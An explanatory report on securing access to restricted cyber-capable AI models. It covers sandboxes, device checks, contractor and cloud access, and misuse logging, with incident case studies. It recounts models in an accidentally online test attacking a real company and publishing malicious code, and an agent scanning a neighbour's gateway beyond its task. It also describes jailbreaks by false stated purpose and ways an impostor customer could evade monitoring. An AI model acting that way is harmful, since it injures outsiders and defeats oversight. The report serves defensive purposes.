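In eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*, Andrew Chipman of the firm ProCircular argued that OpenAI should have physically separated the test environment from the public internet. That seems right for a developer testing a dangerous model on its own computers. The electricity company cannot go that far, because its agent depends on a model in someone else's data centre and needs at least one open route. But it can keep the number of routes small and treat the software at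 the end of each one as part of the barrier.

Popular public services are poor choices for a company's list of allowed outbound connections, because allowing a service also allows connections to whatever anyone has set up there. In the Hugging Face case, the models also took over accounts on four public services, using one as a relay and another to store data.

A sandbox may also contain only some of an agent's tools. In the desktop version of Claude for Government, Anthropic runs shell commands and model-written code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The tools that fetch web pages and handle files run outside it, and an outbound allowlist and approval prompts restrict them instead. A customer who tested only the virtual machine would miss the routes to the network outside it.

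Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after incidents involving Claude. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the company has since strengthened its test systems, set new requirements for outside testers and resumed the tests.

### When the device passes and the access is still wrong

A laptop may pass a device check while the wrong person is using it. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for her part in a scheme that used stolen American identities to place North Korean IT workers in remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. Employers sent laptops to Chapman's home, where she kept them running in a "laptop farm" so that the workers could operate them from abroad. The month before her sentencing, the US Department of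 Justice announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states.

A laptop in one of these farms could pass every check in this section. The employer owned it and could have managed, encrypted and patched it, and it connected from an American home. Hardware attestation would have confirmed all of this. A security key that requires a touch might not have helped, since the person hosting the laptop could touch it. Birkholz and colleagues note that a company may reasonably trust a device on its own premises more than the same device in someone else's hands.

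The stolen identities also weaken the background checks that Anthropic asks its higher-tier customers to carry out, because a check may find nothing wrong with the person whose identity was stolen. The electricity company could hand over laptops in person after checking each employee's face against a photo ID. It could also check the laptops for remote-control software that it did not install. For a red team of at most 75 people, meeting each one is a modest amount of work.

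Allowlisting networks has a similar weakness, because many people share one address. If the electricity company allowlists its VPN's exit address, the payroll staff come from the same address as the analyst. Similarly, a company that wants Claude to reach one of its internal services has to admit a block of 2,048 addresses, which Anthropic uses across its services. Anthropic does not offer separate addresses for each customer, so another customer's requests could come from the same block. The company must rely on credentials to distinguish those requests from its own.

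Checking personal devices thoroughly can intrude on their owners' privacy. Management software that can enforce encryption and patches may also let an employer inspect or erase an employee's own computer, and she could reasonably refuse to install it. NIST allows for giving personal devices access to some resources but not others. Under that approach, the analyst might read email on her own laptop but use the restricted model only on a company laptop.

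OpenAI lists no requirements for the computers of individuals on Daybreak Blue, and Anthropic lists none for Defense Access. Requiring managed devices would exclude most independent researchers, because they have no employer to manage their computers. A signed statement that the computer started cleanly and has current patches would be a less demanding condition, though it would still favour people with newer machines.

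The nightly script may run on a cloud platform instead of a laptop. Questions about ownership and malware protection then have no obvious answer, and the machine may exist for only ten minutes. The company can instead check which account started the job, which approved software image it used and who can change that image. Some cloud machines can also produce hardware-signed evidence of what they are running, so the three roles in RFC 9334 still apply.

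Network rules are also hard to apply to such jobs. A cloud service may send a job's requests from a different address each night, and may give the same address to another customer's job the next day. Allowlisting the service's whole range would also admit other customers' jobs. The company can instead route the job through a fixed exit address that only it controls and allowlist that address, but it then has one more machine to patch and monitor.

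## Giving access to contractors, vendors and cloud platforms

A developer can vet its customers well and still lose control of a restricted model in a third-party environment, which is any system that a contractor, vendor, evaluator or cloud provider runs and that can reach the model. This reportedly happened to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026:

- On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and the partners that would get it. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).
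- On 21 April, Bloomberg published that report. By then the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks.
- By 22 April, Anthropic had said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).
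- On 28 April, a state bulletin, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), stated that Anthropic had reported revoking the access.

The bulletin's launch date is off by a week. If its account of the revocation is correct, the group had access to the model for two to three weeks.

### What Anthropic confirmed and what the group's side claimed

Most of the details come from one anonymous person who spoke to Bloomberg, and Anthropic has confirmed only some of them.

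| Point | Anthropic's position | Bloomberg's source |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use the model? | At first, only that it was investigating a report. Later, according to the state bulletin, that it had revoked the access | Yes, regularly since 7 April |
| Where did they get in? | The report concerned a vendor's environment, with no sign of wider spread | Through a contractor's credentials |
| What did they use it for? | No public statement | Harmless tasks, no cybersecurity work |
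| Did they reach other models? | No other access concerns, according to the bulletin | Yes, other unreleased Anthropic models |

The source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. These are good evidence that the group had access to the model, but they can't show what the group did with it on other days. The members kept to tasks such as building simple websites, reportedly to avoid detection. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic's Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) quotes a report that they belonged to a Discord channel for finding out about unreleased AI models, which makes curiosity a plausible motive.

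Accounts also differ on whose access the group used. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic supplied the credentials. SiliconANGLE reports that the member worked for an outside firm that evaluates Anthropic's models. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor's Keys Unlocked Anthropic's Restricted Mythos AI Preview* refers to "compromised" credentials, which suggests that someone stole them. Most coverage says the group used a member's own access, which seems more likely.

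Anthropic does not appear to have published findings that settle the matter. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), covers outside environments at length but does not mention the April incident.

### How the group found the model

The group had a credential but still had to find the model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group guessed the model's location from the formats Anthropic had used to name earlier models. It knew those formats from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. The hacking group Lapsus$ had entered Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that another group had compromised, and had allegedly taken about four terabytes of data.

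The guess may have been simple. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry of RunSafe Security said the group reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". A request to a hosted model normally includes the model's name, so the service has to check both that the credential is valid and that its holder may use that model. If Fry's account is right, the second check was missing or too loose.

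Each step in the reported chain has a control that could have broken it:

| What reportedly happened | Control that could have broken the chain |
|---|---|
| Data stolen from Mercor revealed Anthropic's naming formats | Security duties for suppliers that also cover the tools they depend on |
| The group guessed the model's location | A check on whether this account may use this model, with refusal as the default |
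| A contractor's access served people outside the contractor's firm | Individual accounts that work only with a hardware key and a managed device |
| The vendor's environment accepted the group's connections | A list of approved network addresses |
| The access lasted at least two weeks | Log review and quick revocation |

Checking each account's right to use a model would probably have helped most, because that check still works after the model's name leaks. An unguessable name would only have delayed the group, because dozens of partner organisations needed the name to use the model, and it would have spread through their scripts and error messages.

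The right control for the contractor depends on whether someone stole the password or the contractor misused their own access. A hardware key would probably stop a thief with a copied password, but it would not stop a contractor who signs in properly and then types in friends' requests. In that case the vendor would have to notice the unusual use, or deter it with a contract that names the person responsible.

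David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That is a reasonable worry about any large program, but the group reportedly got in through a contractor, not a partner like Apple or Microsoft, so a shorter list of partners would not have stopped them. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but offered no direct evidence.

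### A test environment that was online by mistake

The April incident involved unauthorized people reaching a model. Authorized people ran the tests that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, but the models could reach systems that should have been off limits. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that builds cybersecurity evaluations. The environment had an open internet connection, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

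The tests had serious consequences for outsiders. In one, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

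Anthropic's first review, in July, also missed a fourth incident, which the company disclosed on 9 September. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in an environment that the same partner had built. The incident dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The review had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as severe.

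In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone at either company had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before the review, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. This is the right question to ask about any shared environment, because each company can easily assume the other is checking. Anthropic acknowledged that both sides could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. In August it added that its security work earlier in the year had missed third-party evaluations "above all", and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact.

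Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several more:

1. Run each test in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, and keep the API key outside the sandbox. Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
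2. Have the model itself look for ways out of the sandbox before the tests begin, under close supervision and without internet access.
3. Confirm that the task has a solution. A model whose target is offline may go looking for another one.
4. State in the prompt which targets and actions the test permits.
5. Monitor the model's actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves the permitted scope.

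The fourth practice includes a small change of wording prompted by the July incidents. The old prompts wrongly described the machines as offline, and the models often mistook real systems for part of the simulation. Anthropic later judged that the models had also ignored good evidence that the systems were real. Evaluators should now instruct the model not to use the internet, because that instruction still makes sense if someone has left a connection open.

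Some tests need internet access, so evaluators can't rely on isolation to contain the model. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. For such tests, Anthropic now works with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

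These practices cover evaluators and other partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing a companion set for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without the usual cyber safeguards.

### A procedure for outside access

An approved customer faces a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose the electricity company hires a firm to maintain the script that queries the model every night. Before the firm starts work, the company could take five steps.

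First, it lists every environment that can reach the model, including ones that belong to someone else. The list might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Environment | Who runs it | Who or what can use the model | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved workspace | The company | The analyst and five colleagues | When they leave the security team |
| Cloud job for the nightly script | The company, on a cloud platform | One service account | When the company retires the script |
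| Virtual desktop for maintenance | The company | Two named engineers from the outside firm | 31 March 2027 |
| Penetration tester's own account | The testing firm | The firm's testers | The company doesn't control this |

The last column shows any access that nobody at the company can end. The company should also name an employee to check each row. In the Irregular case, someone might have tested the internet connection if the table had included a row for the test environment and named a person responsible for that connection.

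Second, the company gives each outside engineer an individual account. A shared login makes it harder to tell from the log who did what, and it may break the customer's contract. In its agreement with California State University, OpenAI (2026) allows only one person per end-user account and forbids sharing login details.

Third, it isolates the work. The engineers could use a virtual desktop, a computer that the company runs and they operate remotely, so that no credential reaches their own machines. From there they should be able to reach the one model they need and nothing else at the provider. The April group seems to have bypassed this control.

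The engineers may not need access to the model. They could edit the script and submit the changes to the company, which would run the script under its own service account. The firm would then hold no credential to lose, but the company would have to review the changes carefully before running the script.

Fourth, the company sets an end date when it creates each account. If the engineers' contract runs to 31 March, their accounts should stop working automatically that night. This is safer than relying on someone to close them, because access continues only if someone decides to extend it.

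Fifth, the company's contract should require the firm to follow the same rules on devices, sign-in and reporting that the company has accepted from the developer, and to impose them on its own subcontractors. Mercor's breach began in a tool that Mercor used, so a contract that covered only Mercor's own systems might have left out the weak point.

A vendor can promise in a contract to report misuse, but it can report only what it notices, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection. The company should therefore also reserve the right to test the vendor's environment and see its logs. If a small customer lacks the bargaining power to get these rights from a large vendor, it may be better off keeping the model out of that vendor's systems.

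### What OpenAI's customers sign

OpenAI sets out its customers' duties in a participant addendum, which becomes part of their main contract. The Albanian application form, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, includes the English text of the addendum as of August 2026, when the addendum still used the name Trusted Access for Cyber. In the introduction to the English form, *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI acknowledges that extra checks on applicants will not prevent all misuse.

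The addendum covers the customer's organisation ID, its API keys and the individual user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The customer may use them only to let "its own personnel" do approved defensive work, and may give access only to personnel with a valid need. It may not share the credentials with third parties, and it needs OpenAI's prior written consent to share or sell the model's capabilities.

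The addendum does not define "personnel". An engineer who works full time in the electricity company's office under its supervision might count as personnel, even if another firm pays her. A maintenance firm that runs the script from its own premises looks much more like a third party. The company would be wise to get OpenAI's written consent before giving that firm a key.

The addendum requires the customer to notify OpenAI "immediately" if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorised use. OpenAI's agreement with California State University, which covers ordinary services, requires only prompt notice once the university is aware of unauthorised access. Under the addendum, the customer must therefore report a strange request in the log on the day an analyst sees it, even if she hasn't yet worked out what it means. The duty also applies when approved staff use the model for an unapproved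 purpose.

The customer is responsible for everything done with its approved credentials. It also indemnifies OpenAI, which means it promises to cover certain costs if someone else makes a claim. Suppose the maintenance firm received a key without OpenAI's consent, an engineer left it in a public file, and a thief used it to attack a neighbouring company. If the neighbour sued OpenAI and won damages, the electricity company would have to pay them, along with reasonable legal fees, and the liability limits in its main contract would not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally accept such a clause are exempt.

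The indemnity gives customers a strong reason to guard their keys. It could also tempt a frightened customer to investigate quietly before telling anyone, even though OpenAI needs to know immediately to stop the thief. The duty to report counters this, because staying silent would be another breach of the same contract. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks security requires it, but it has to know about a problem before it can act.

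Under the additional terms that government customers accept, contractors and security vendors may use government access only to support the government work that OpenAI approved. They may not resell this access, build it into a product or pass other people's traffic through it.

### Doing security work for clients

A penetration testing firm wants the model mainly to test other people's systems. An OpenAI help page from the period of GPT-5.5 limited the program to internal use and ruled out customers, external users and traffic from customers' products. The same page allowed an organisation to test systems it did not own if it had explicit authorisation. These rules are hard for a testing firm to reconcile, because its staff are internal users but its work is for clients. Firms such as IBM and CrowdStrike now use OpenAI's restricted models on behalf of customers under separate partner arrangements.

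Anthropic distinguishes internal from external use more explicitly. Approval for any tier covers internal use, meaning work on the customer's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers bug bounty research done independently rather than for a client. External use needs a second approval, and each service or product needs its own.

| Type of external use | What the client can do | Status in early December 2026 |
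|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receives finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Never prompts the model or sees its raw output | Open |
| Constrained product | Uses a defensive tool built on the model, but can't direct the model or see its raw output | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Uses any other product, such as one that lets the client prompt the model | Not yet open |

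The categories differ in how much control the client has over the model. In a managed service, staff at a firm that Anthropic has vetted control the model and read the results before the client does. A constrained product lacks that human review. A client could also hide instructions in the code it submits for scanning, so the product's developer has to prevent the model from following them. An unconstrained product would let a client that has never passed Anthropic's vetting ask the model for anything.

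In October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for any products, but it opened the middle category within about two months. The October rules also required managed services to confirm six security commitments. Applicants now name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves clients without approval can lose all access.

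Anthropic also considers who the work is ultimately for. Under its October rules, it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it saw a higher risk that they would pass the capability on.

If the electricity company wants outside testers to attack its remote-access gateway, it can't give them some of its own seats. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for access, probably because it would otherwise have checked the electricity company's staff and controls but not the testers using the model. The testing firm then has to meet the tier's requirements itself, and its testers count towards its own user limit.

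This arrangement takes time to set up. The firm needs approval for its tier before it can apply to offer a managed service, and Red Team reviews were still running late in early December. The second application adds about another week. A company that wants a test in January should probably choose a firm that already has both approvals.

This arrangement also leaves some of the evidence with the firm, because the testers' requests appear under its account. The electricity company's logs will show the attack on its gateway but not the prompts behind it. Under the rules on managed services, the client doesn't receive the model's raw output either. The company could still require the firm to include with its report a record of which tester was working, when, and against which machines.

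### Reaching the model through a cloud platform

Many companies buy AI models through a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The developer may then see less of how customers use its model. According to an older version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the technology behind Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI generally gave Anthropic no access to customers' prompts or the model's answers. That protects confidential code, but it also prevents the developer from checking those prompts and answers for misuse.

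The first difficulty is matching the cloud account to the organisation that Anthropic vetted, so Anthropic has cloud customers link their account to an Anthropic organisation before they apply. On AWS, an administrator enters the account's 12-digit number and creates a verification role (a set of permissions) in the account. An impostor might know a company's account number but could not create the role without rights inside the account. On Google Cloud, the administrator runs a command that Anthropic supplies.

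Linking an account shows who controls it, but not who uses it. A large company's cloud account may be open to hundreds of engineers, most of whom do no security work. Under Anthropic's October rules, approval on several platforms automatically applied to every workspace in a linked account. By early December, the instructions called for an administrator to turn on the tier for linked accounts first. Anthropic advises customers with more than one tier to keep each tier in a separate workspace, role or cloud account.

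The electricity company could go further and create a cloud account just for the restricted model, with only the security team and the nightly script in it. This matters especially for the upper tiers. Anthropic's instructions describe a seat count in its own console but not in linked cloud accounts, so the company may have to count seats there itself. The company can link more accounts later without a new application, and it should add each one to the list of environments.

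For every project, Google Cloud Agent Platform requires the customer to accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. This restores some of Anthropic's view of the traffic, but it also sends the customer's prompts to a second company.

Bedrock is the exception, as it does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the Cyber Verification Program requires by default. For now, the program is oddly open there only to organisations exempt from data retention, meaning those whose traffic Anthropic has agreed not to keep. Anthropic plans to offer eligible organisations an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which they would store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

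OpenAI's customers can also use Bedrock. The participant addendum still applies, but it attaches to a version of OpenAI's services agreement that Amazon publishes. A company that uses both Bedrock and OpenAI directly should compare the two services agreements, since their terms may differ even though the restricted access is the same.

Some customers reach Claude through a coding tool or another company's app. The platform gives the customer a short-lived enrolment link to connect its profile to a verified Anthropic account. Customers cannot get Specialized Access this way. The electricity company would also have to add the app's maker to its list of environments, because a break-in at that company could expose the analyst's prompts even if her own laptop and account were secure.

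## Logging use and reviewing it for misuse

The electricity company may have an analyst, a nightly script, an AI agent and an outside firm all sending requests to the same model. Vetting, sign-in and device checks determine who can send those requests. The company and the developer both need a log, and someone has to read it to find out how the model was used.

### One log record, field by field

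The analyst asks an agent to test a lab copy of the company's remote-access gateway. The agent runs a port scan, which tries a machine's network connections to see which are open. A full record of that request might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Field | Entry | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Both |
| Request ID | req-7f31c | The developer issues it, the company saves it |
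| Person | staff-4417 | The company |
| Acting program | testing-agent, started by planning-agent | The company |
| Credential | Access token for the account "gateway-tests" | Both |
| Device | Laptop PC-0932, passed its check at 10:00 | The company |
| Model and tier | Mythos 5.2, Defense Access | The developer |
| Tool actions | Port scan of gw-lab-02 and 203.0.113.40 | Each sees a part |
| Stated purpose | Check the lab gateway for the flaw announced on 1 December | The analyst types it |
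| Authorising ticket | SEC-2291 | The company |
| Target system | gw-lab-02 | The company |

The developer and the company each hold only part of the record, and the request ID links the two parts. The developer doesn't know which laptop the analyst used or what her manager approved, and the company may not know which safeguards the developer applied to the request.

A full record of even a single tool command requires logs from both the model's developer and the company using it. When an agent works on the company's machines, the model issues a command and a company machine runs it. The developer receives the command and whatever output the machine sends back. If the agent writes a program that contacts an address without printing it, only the company's firewall will record the connection.

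### Investigating a scan of the wrong gateway

At 11:20 a neighbouring water company calls to complain that someone at the electricity company has scanned its gateway, which has the address 203.0.113.40. An investigator works backwards from that address:

1. A search of the tool actions finds one request that touched the address, at 10:42.
2. The credential and the acting program show that the testing agent ran the scan, and that the planning agent had given it the work.
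3. The person field names the analyst. The request came through her own laptop, which had passed its check, so a thief with a copied token is unlikely.
4. The ticket shows that her manager approved a test of gw-lab-02, and nothing else, from 2 to 4 December.
5. The request ID leads to the stored conversation. The analyst's prompt named only the lab copy. The planning agent had read a settings file copied from the real gateway, found the water company's address listed there as a backup connection, and added it to the scan.

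The investigator now knows that an agent working for the analyst ran the scan because it wrongly treated an address in a file as part of the test. The company can apologise to its neighbour and block the address. Without the ticket, the analyst would have had no proof that anyone had approved a test.

### Matching a purpose to a permission

The stated purpose is the least reliable field in the record, because users can type whatever they like. It counts as evidence only when a reviewer can match it to a ticket authorising work on the named target. The ticket should predate the request, come from someone other than the requester, and cover that target on the date of the request. If the target belongs to someone outside the user's organisation, its owner must also have agreed. For example, an electricity company can't authorise an attack on a water company's systems.

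Attackers have already misused a model by lying about their purpose. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps.

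The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and each job looked legitimate by itself. The tools were mostly standard open-source programs that real testers use, so a list of tool names wouldn't have exposed the group either. The attack's persistence eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

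The missing control was a check that the targets had agreed to be tested. The group used ordinary Claude accounts, not a restricted model, and nobody had asked it for proof of permission. A real firm testing 30 organisations would have had an agreement with each one. Asking for a ticket number would have achieved little, because the operators could have invented one, so the developer would have needed confirmation from the targets' owners.

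One possible method is to give the tester a random code and have the owner publish it on the target's domain, as website owners already do to prove to a search engine that a site is theirs. This could work for a public website but not for a server deep inside a company's network, and some owners would prefer not to announce that a test is under way.

Even a real permission may not cover everything a user does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who broke into and extorted two companies and claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. The criminal could truthfully have given "bug bounty research" as the purpose, and the companies' programs invited it. But a bounty program gives permission to find and report a flaw, not to copy the customer database. A reviewer therefore has to compare the ticket with both the stated purpose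 and the tool actions.

### Why developers want records over time

A reviewer who sees one request at a time can miss an attack that spans several. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. An analyst might reasonably ask either question, but when someone with no connection to the company asks both, they look more like preparation for a break-in.

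How often a user repeats a prompt can matter as much as what the prompt says. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. A reviewer who saw only the successful prompt would not know about the failed attempts.

Stolen credentials are another reason to review logs over a longer period. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals used a victim company's API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, a hacktivist ran a campaign for a month on stolen keys alone, rotating them so that the traffic mixed with the owners' traffic. The developer's log recorded all of it as the legitimate customers' use. To notice the theft, a monitor has to compare a key's use today with its use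 last week, for example by hours, network addresses and volume.

Reviewers can find some of this evidence without reading prompts. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude received thousands of requests at peak, at a sustained rate of several operations per second, faster than any human could type. It also took in far more data than it wrote, because it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

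It is less clear how long the records need to be kept. Anthropic keeps traffic from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days, so if an attacker waits 31 days between two steps, the records will never contain both at once. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that 30 days is the right number. The hacktivist's campaign would only just have fitted within 30 days. Anthropic found the January 2026 test incident in its own transcripts about seven months later, which it could not have done if it had deleted them after 30 days.

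### Who keeps the data and who gets the alerts

Before June 2026, many business customers had zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing them. Anthropic ended that arrangement by default for its most capable models on 9 June. Since then, Anthropic has designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI has designed Private Safety Processing, which both look for patterns over time without giving the companies' staff access to the content.

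| | 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic, or the cloud platform on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs detection | Automated systems, with human review of flagged content | Anthropic's software, or the cloud provider on Bedrock and Google-managed services | OpenAI's automated systems |
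| Who sees alerts | Anthropic | The customer sees the details. Anthropic gets an alert without the content | The customer sees the full alert. OpenAI sees its category and severity |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force by default for Mythos and Fable models | Public beta for eligible customers since 23 November | Previewed on 19 August, with no general release announced |

Only 30-day retention is in general use. Under it, Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can read one in certain cases, such as when automated systems flag it for potential harm. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the content or must keep it by law. Anthropic lets some eligible customers use Fable models with zero data retention until they can move to EFS.

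EFS keeps the 30-day period but changes where the data is stored. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) explains that encrypted safety records, which may include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning, go into storage that the customer provides. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case.

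A Safety Case lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged conversations, but not their text. The customer can load it into the system its security team already uses for alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Flags can also concern an agent that went beyond what its user wanted, like the one that scanned the water company. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* reports that the customer reviews the flagged conversations and has seven calendar days to respond to Anthropic.

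That review may be difficult because, according to Exame, the customer's staff cannot directly read the encrypted safety records, even though the records are stored in the customer's account. The electricity company should therefore keep its own readable log, or at least confirm before an alert arrives that it can retrieve a conversation by its ID number.

According to Abdullahi, EFS also does not cover uploaded files, the results of batch processing (large sets of requests that the system handles later), code-execution containers or the session data of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. If the company moved its nightly check to batch processing, EFS would not cover the results, and the company would have to monitor them another way.

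OpenAI has published much less about its system. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that early customers were testing it and OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. OpenAI does not appear to have announced the rollout or the paper by early December. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false alarms. OpenAI said that customers who want to appeal can investigate in their own systems and choose what to share.

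### The privacy objection

Anthropic wrote in a risk report that the June retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not do the same, but that it considered retention essential to catch attacks spread over many requests. Many businesses did decline to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

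For security work the objection is more serious. The analyst's prompts may describe an unpatched vulnerability in a power company's gateway and a working exploit for it. A month of such prompts from hundreds of organisations would be very valuable to a spy. Courts can also demand stored data. In 2025, a court in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. Anthropic's general policy allows it to store content it flags for up to two years.

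Moving the data to the customer removes the single large archive, but the provider's software still has to decrypt the prompts to scan them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that promising employees cannot see the data is different from promising the company's systems cannot. When that comparison was published, before the EFS beta, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria its software uses to classify activity as unsafe.

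Confidential computing might narrow this gap. It uses hardware that hides data from a machine's operator while a program processes it, and that can attest to which program is running. A customer could then check that only the agreed scanning software can read its prompts. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Each update makes the scanner a different program, so the customer has to decide again whether to trust it.

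The case for retaining logs seems considerably stronger for a restricted model than for a public one. A developer that relaxes safeguards for approved users is less able to stop harmful requests as they happen, so it depends more on noticing patterns afterwards. Approved users have also applied for relaxed safeguards in exchange for having their use logged, whereas a law firm that uses Fable 5 to summarise contracts gains nothing from relaxed cyber safeguards. This supports keeping records of restricted use, but not storing all of them with one company.

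### When the customer is the suspect

EFS suits an honest company with a dishonest employee or a stolen key, because the company wants to find out about the misuse and can match the conversation to staff records and tickets that Anthropic can't see. The company has to supply the reviewers. If the alerts go to the security team that uses the model, an analyst might end up reviewing her own case, so an audit or compliance officer with no access to the model would be a better recipient.

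An impostor firm that has passed vetting is a harder problem, because it learns from the alert that someone has noticed. It then has up to seven days to finish its work, and can then report that the activity was an authorised test. The firm also controls the storage and the keys, so it could delete the records or cut off access to them. Anthropic would presumably notice that its scans had stopped working, but by then the evidence might be gone.

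Anthropic still has some evidence of its own, because Metz reports that it receives an alert whenever its software identifies a potential problem. The real-time safeguards and usage rules also continue to apply. Anthropic could therefore see, for example, that one customer had received 12 alerts for offensive hacking in a month and had called every one a false alarm, but it could not tell whether the customer was lying. OpenAI would be in much the same position, since it would have to use a category and a severity level to decide whether to act.

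In such a case the provider must either cut off a customer that may be innocent or take the customer's word. It could avoid this choice by requiring the customer to show the flagged conversations, and the permission for the test, to an independent reviewer whom both sides trust. A customer that refused would lose its access. A bank could use a reviewer with clearance to see its data. Neither company has published such a procedure.

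The question is most urgent for restricted models, because their users can do the most harm. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires by default that the company's staff be able to review flagged content. That default is sensible, and Anthropic should be more reluctant to waive it for a two-year-old security testing firm than for a bank that a regulator already inspects.

### Five real alerts in 105

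Suppose a developer has 10,000 approved users and 5 of them are misusing the model. Its monitor flags 99% of misusers and mistakenly flags 1% of honest users. On average, it will flag 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 misusers and 0.01 × 9,995 = 99.95 honest users. Even with a monitor this accurate, only about 5 of the 105 flagged users are misusing the model.

The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

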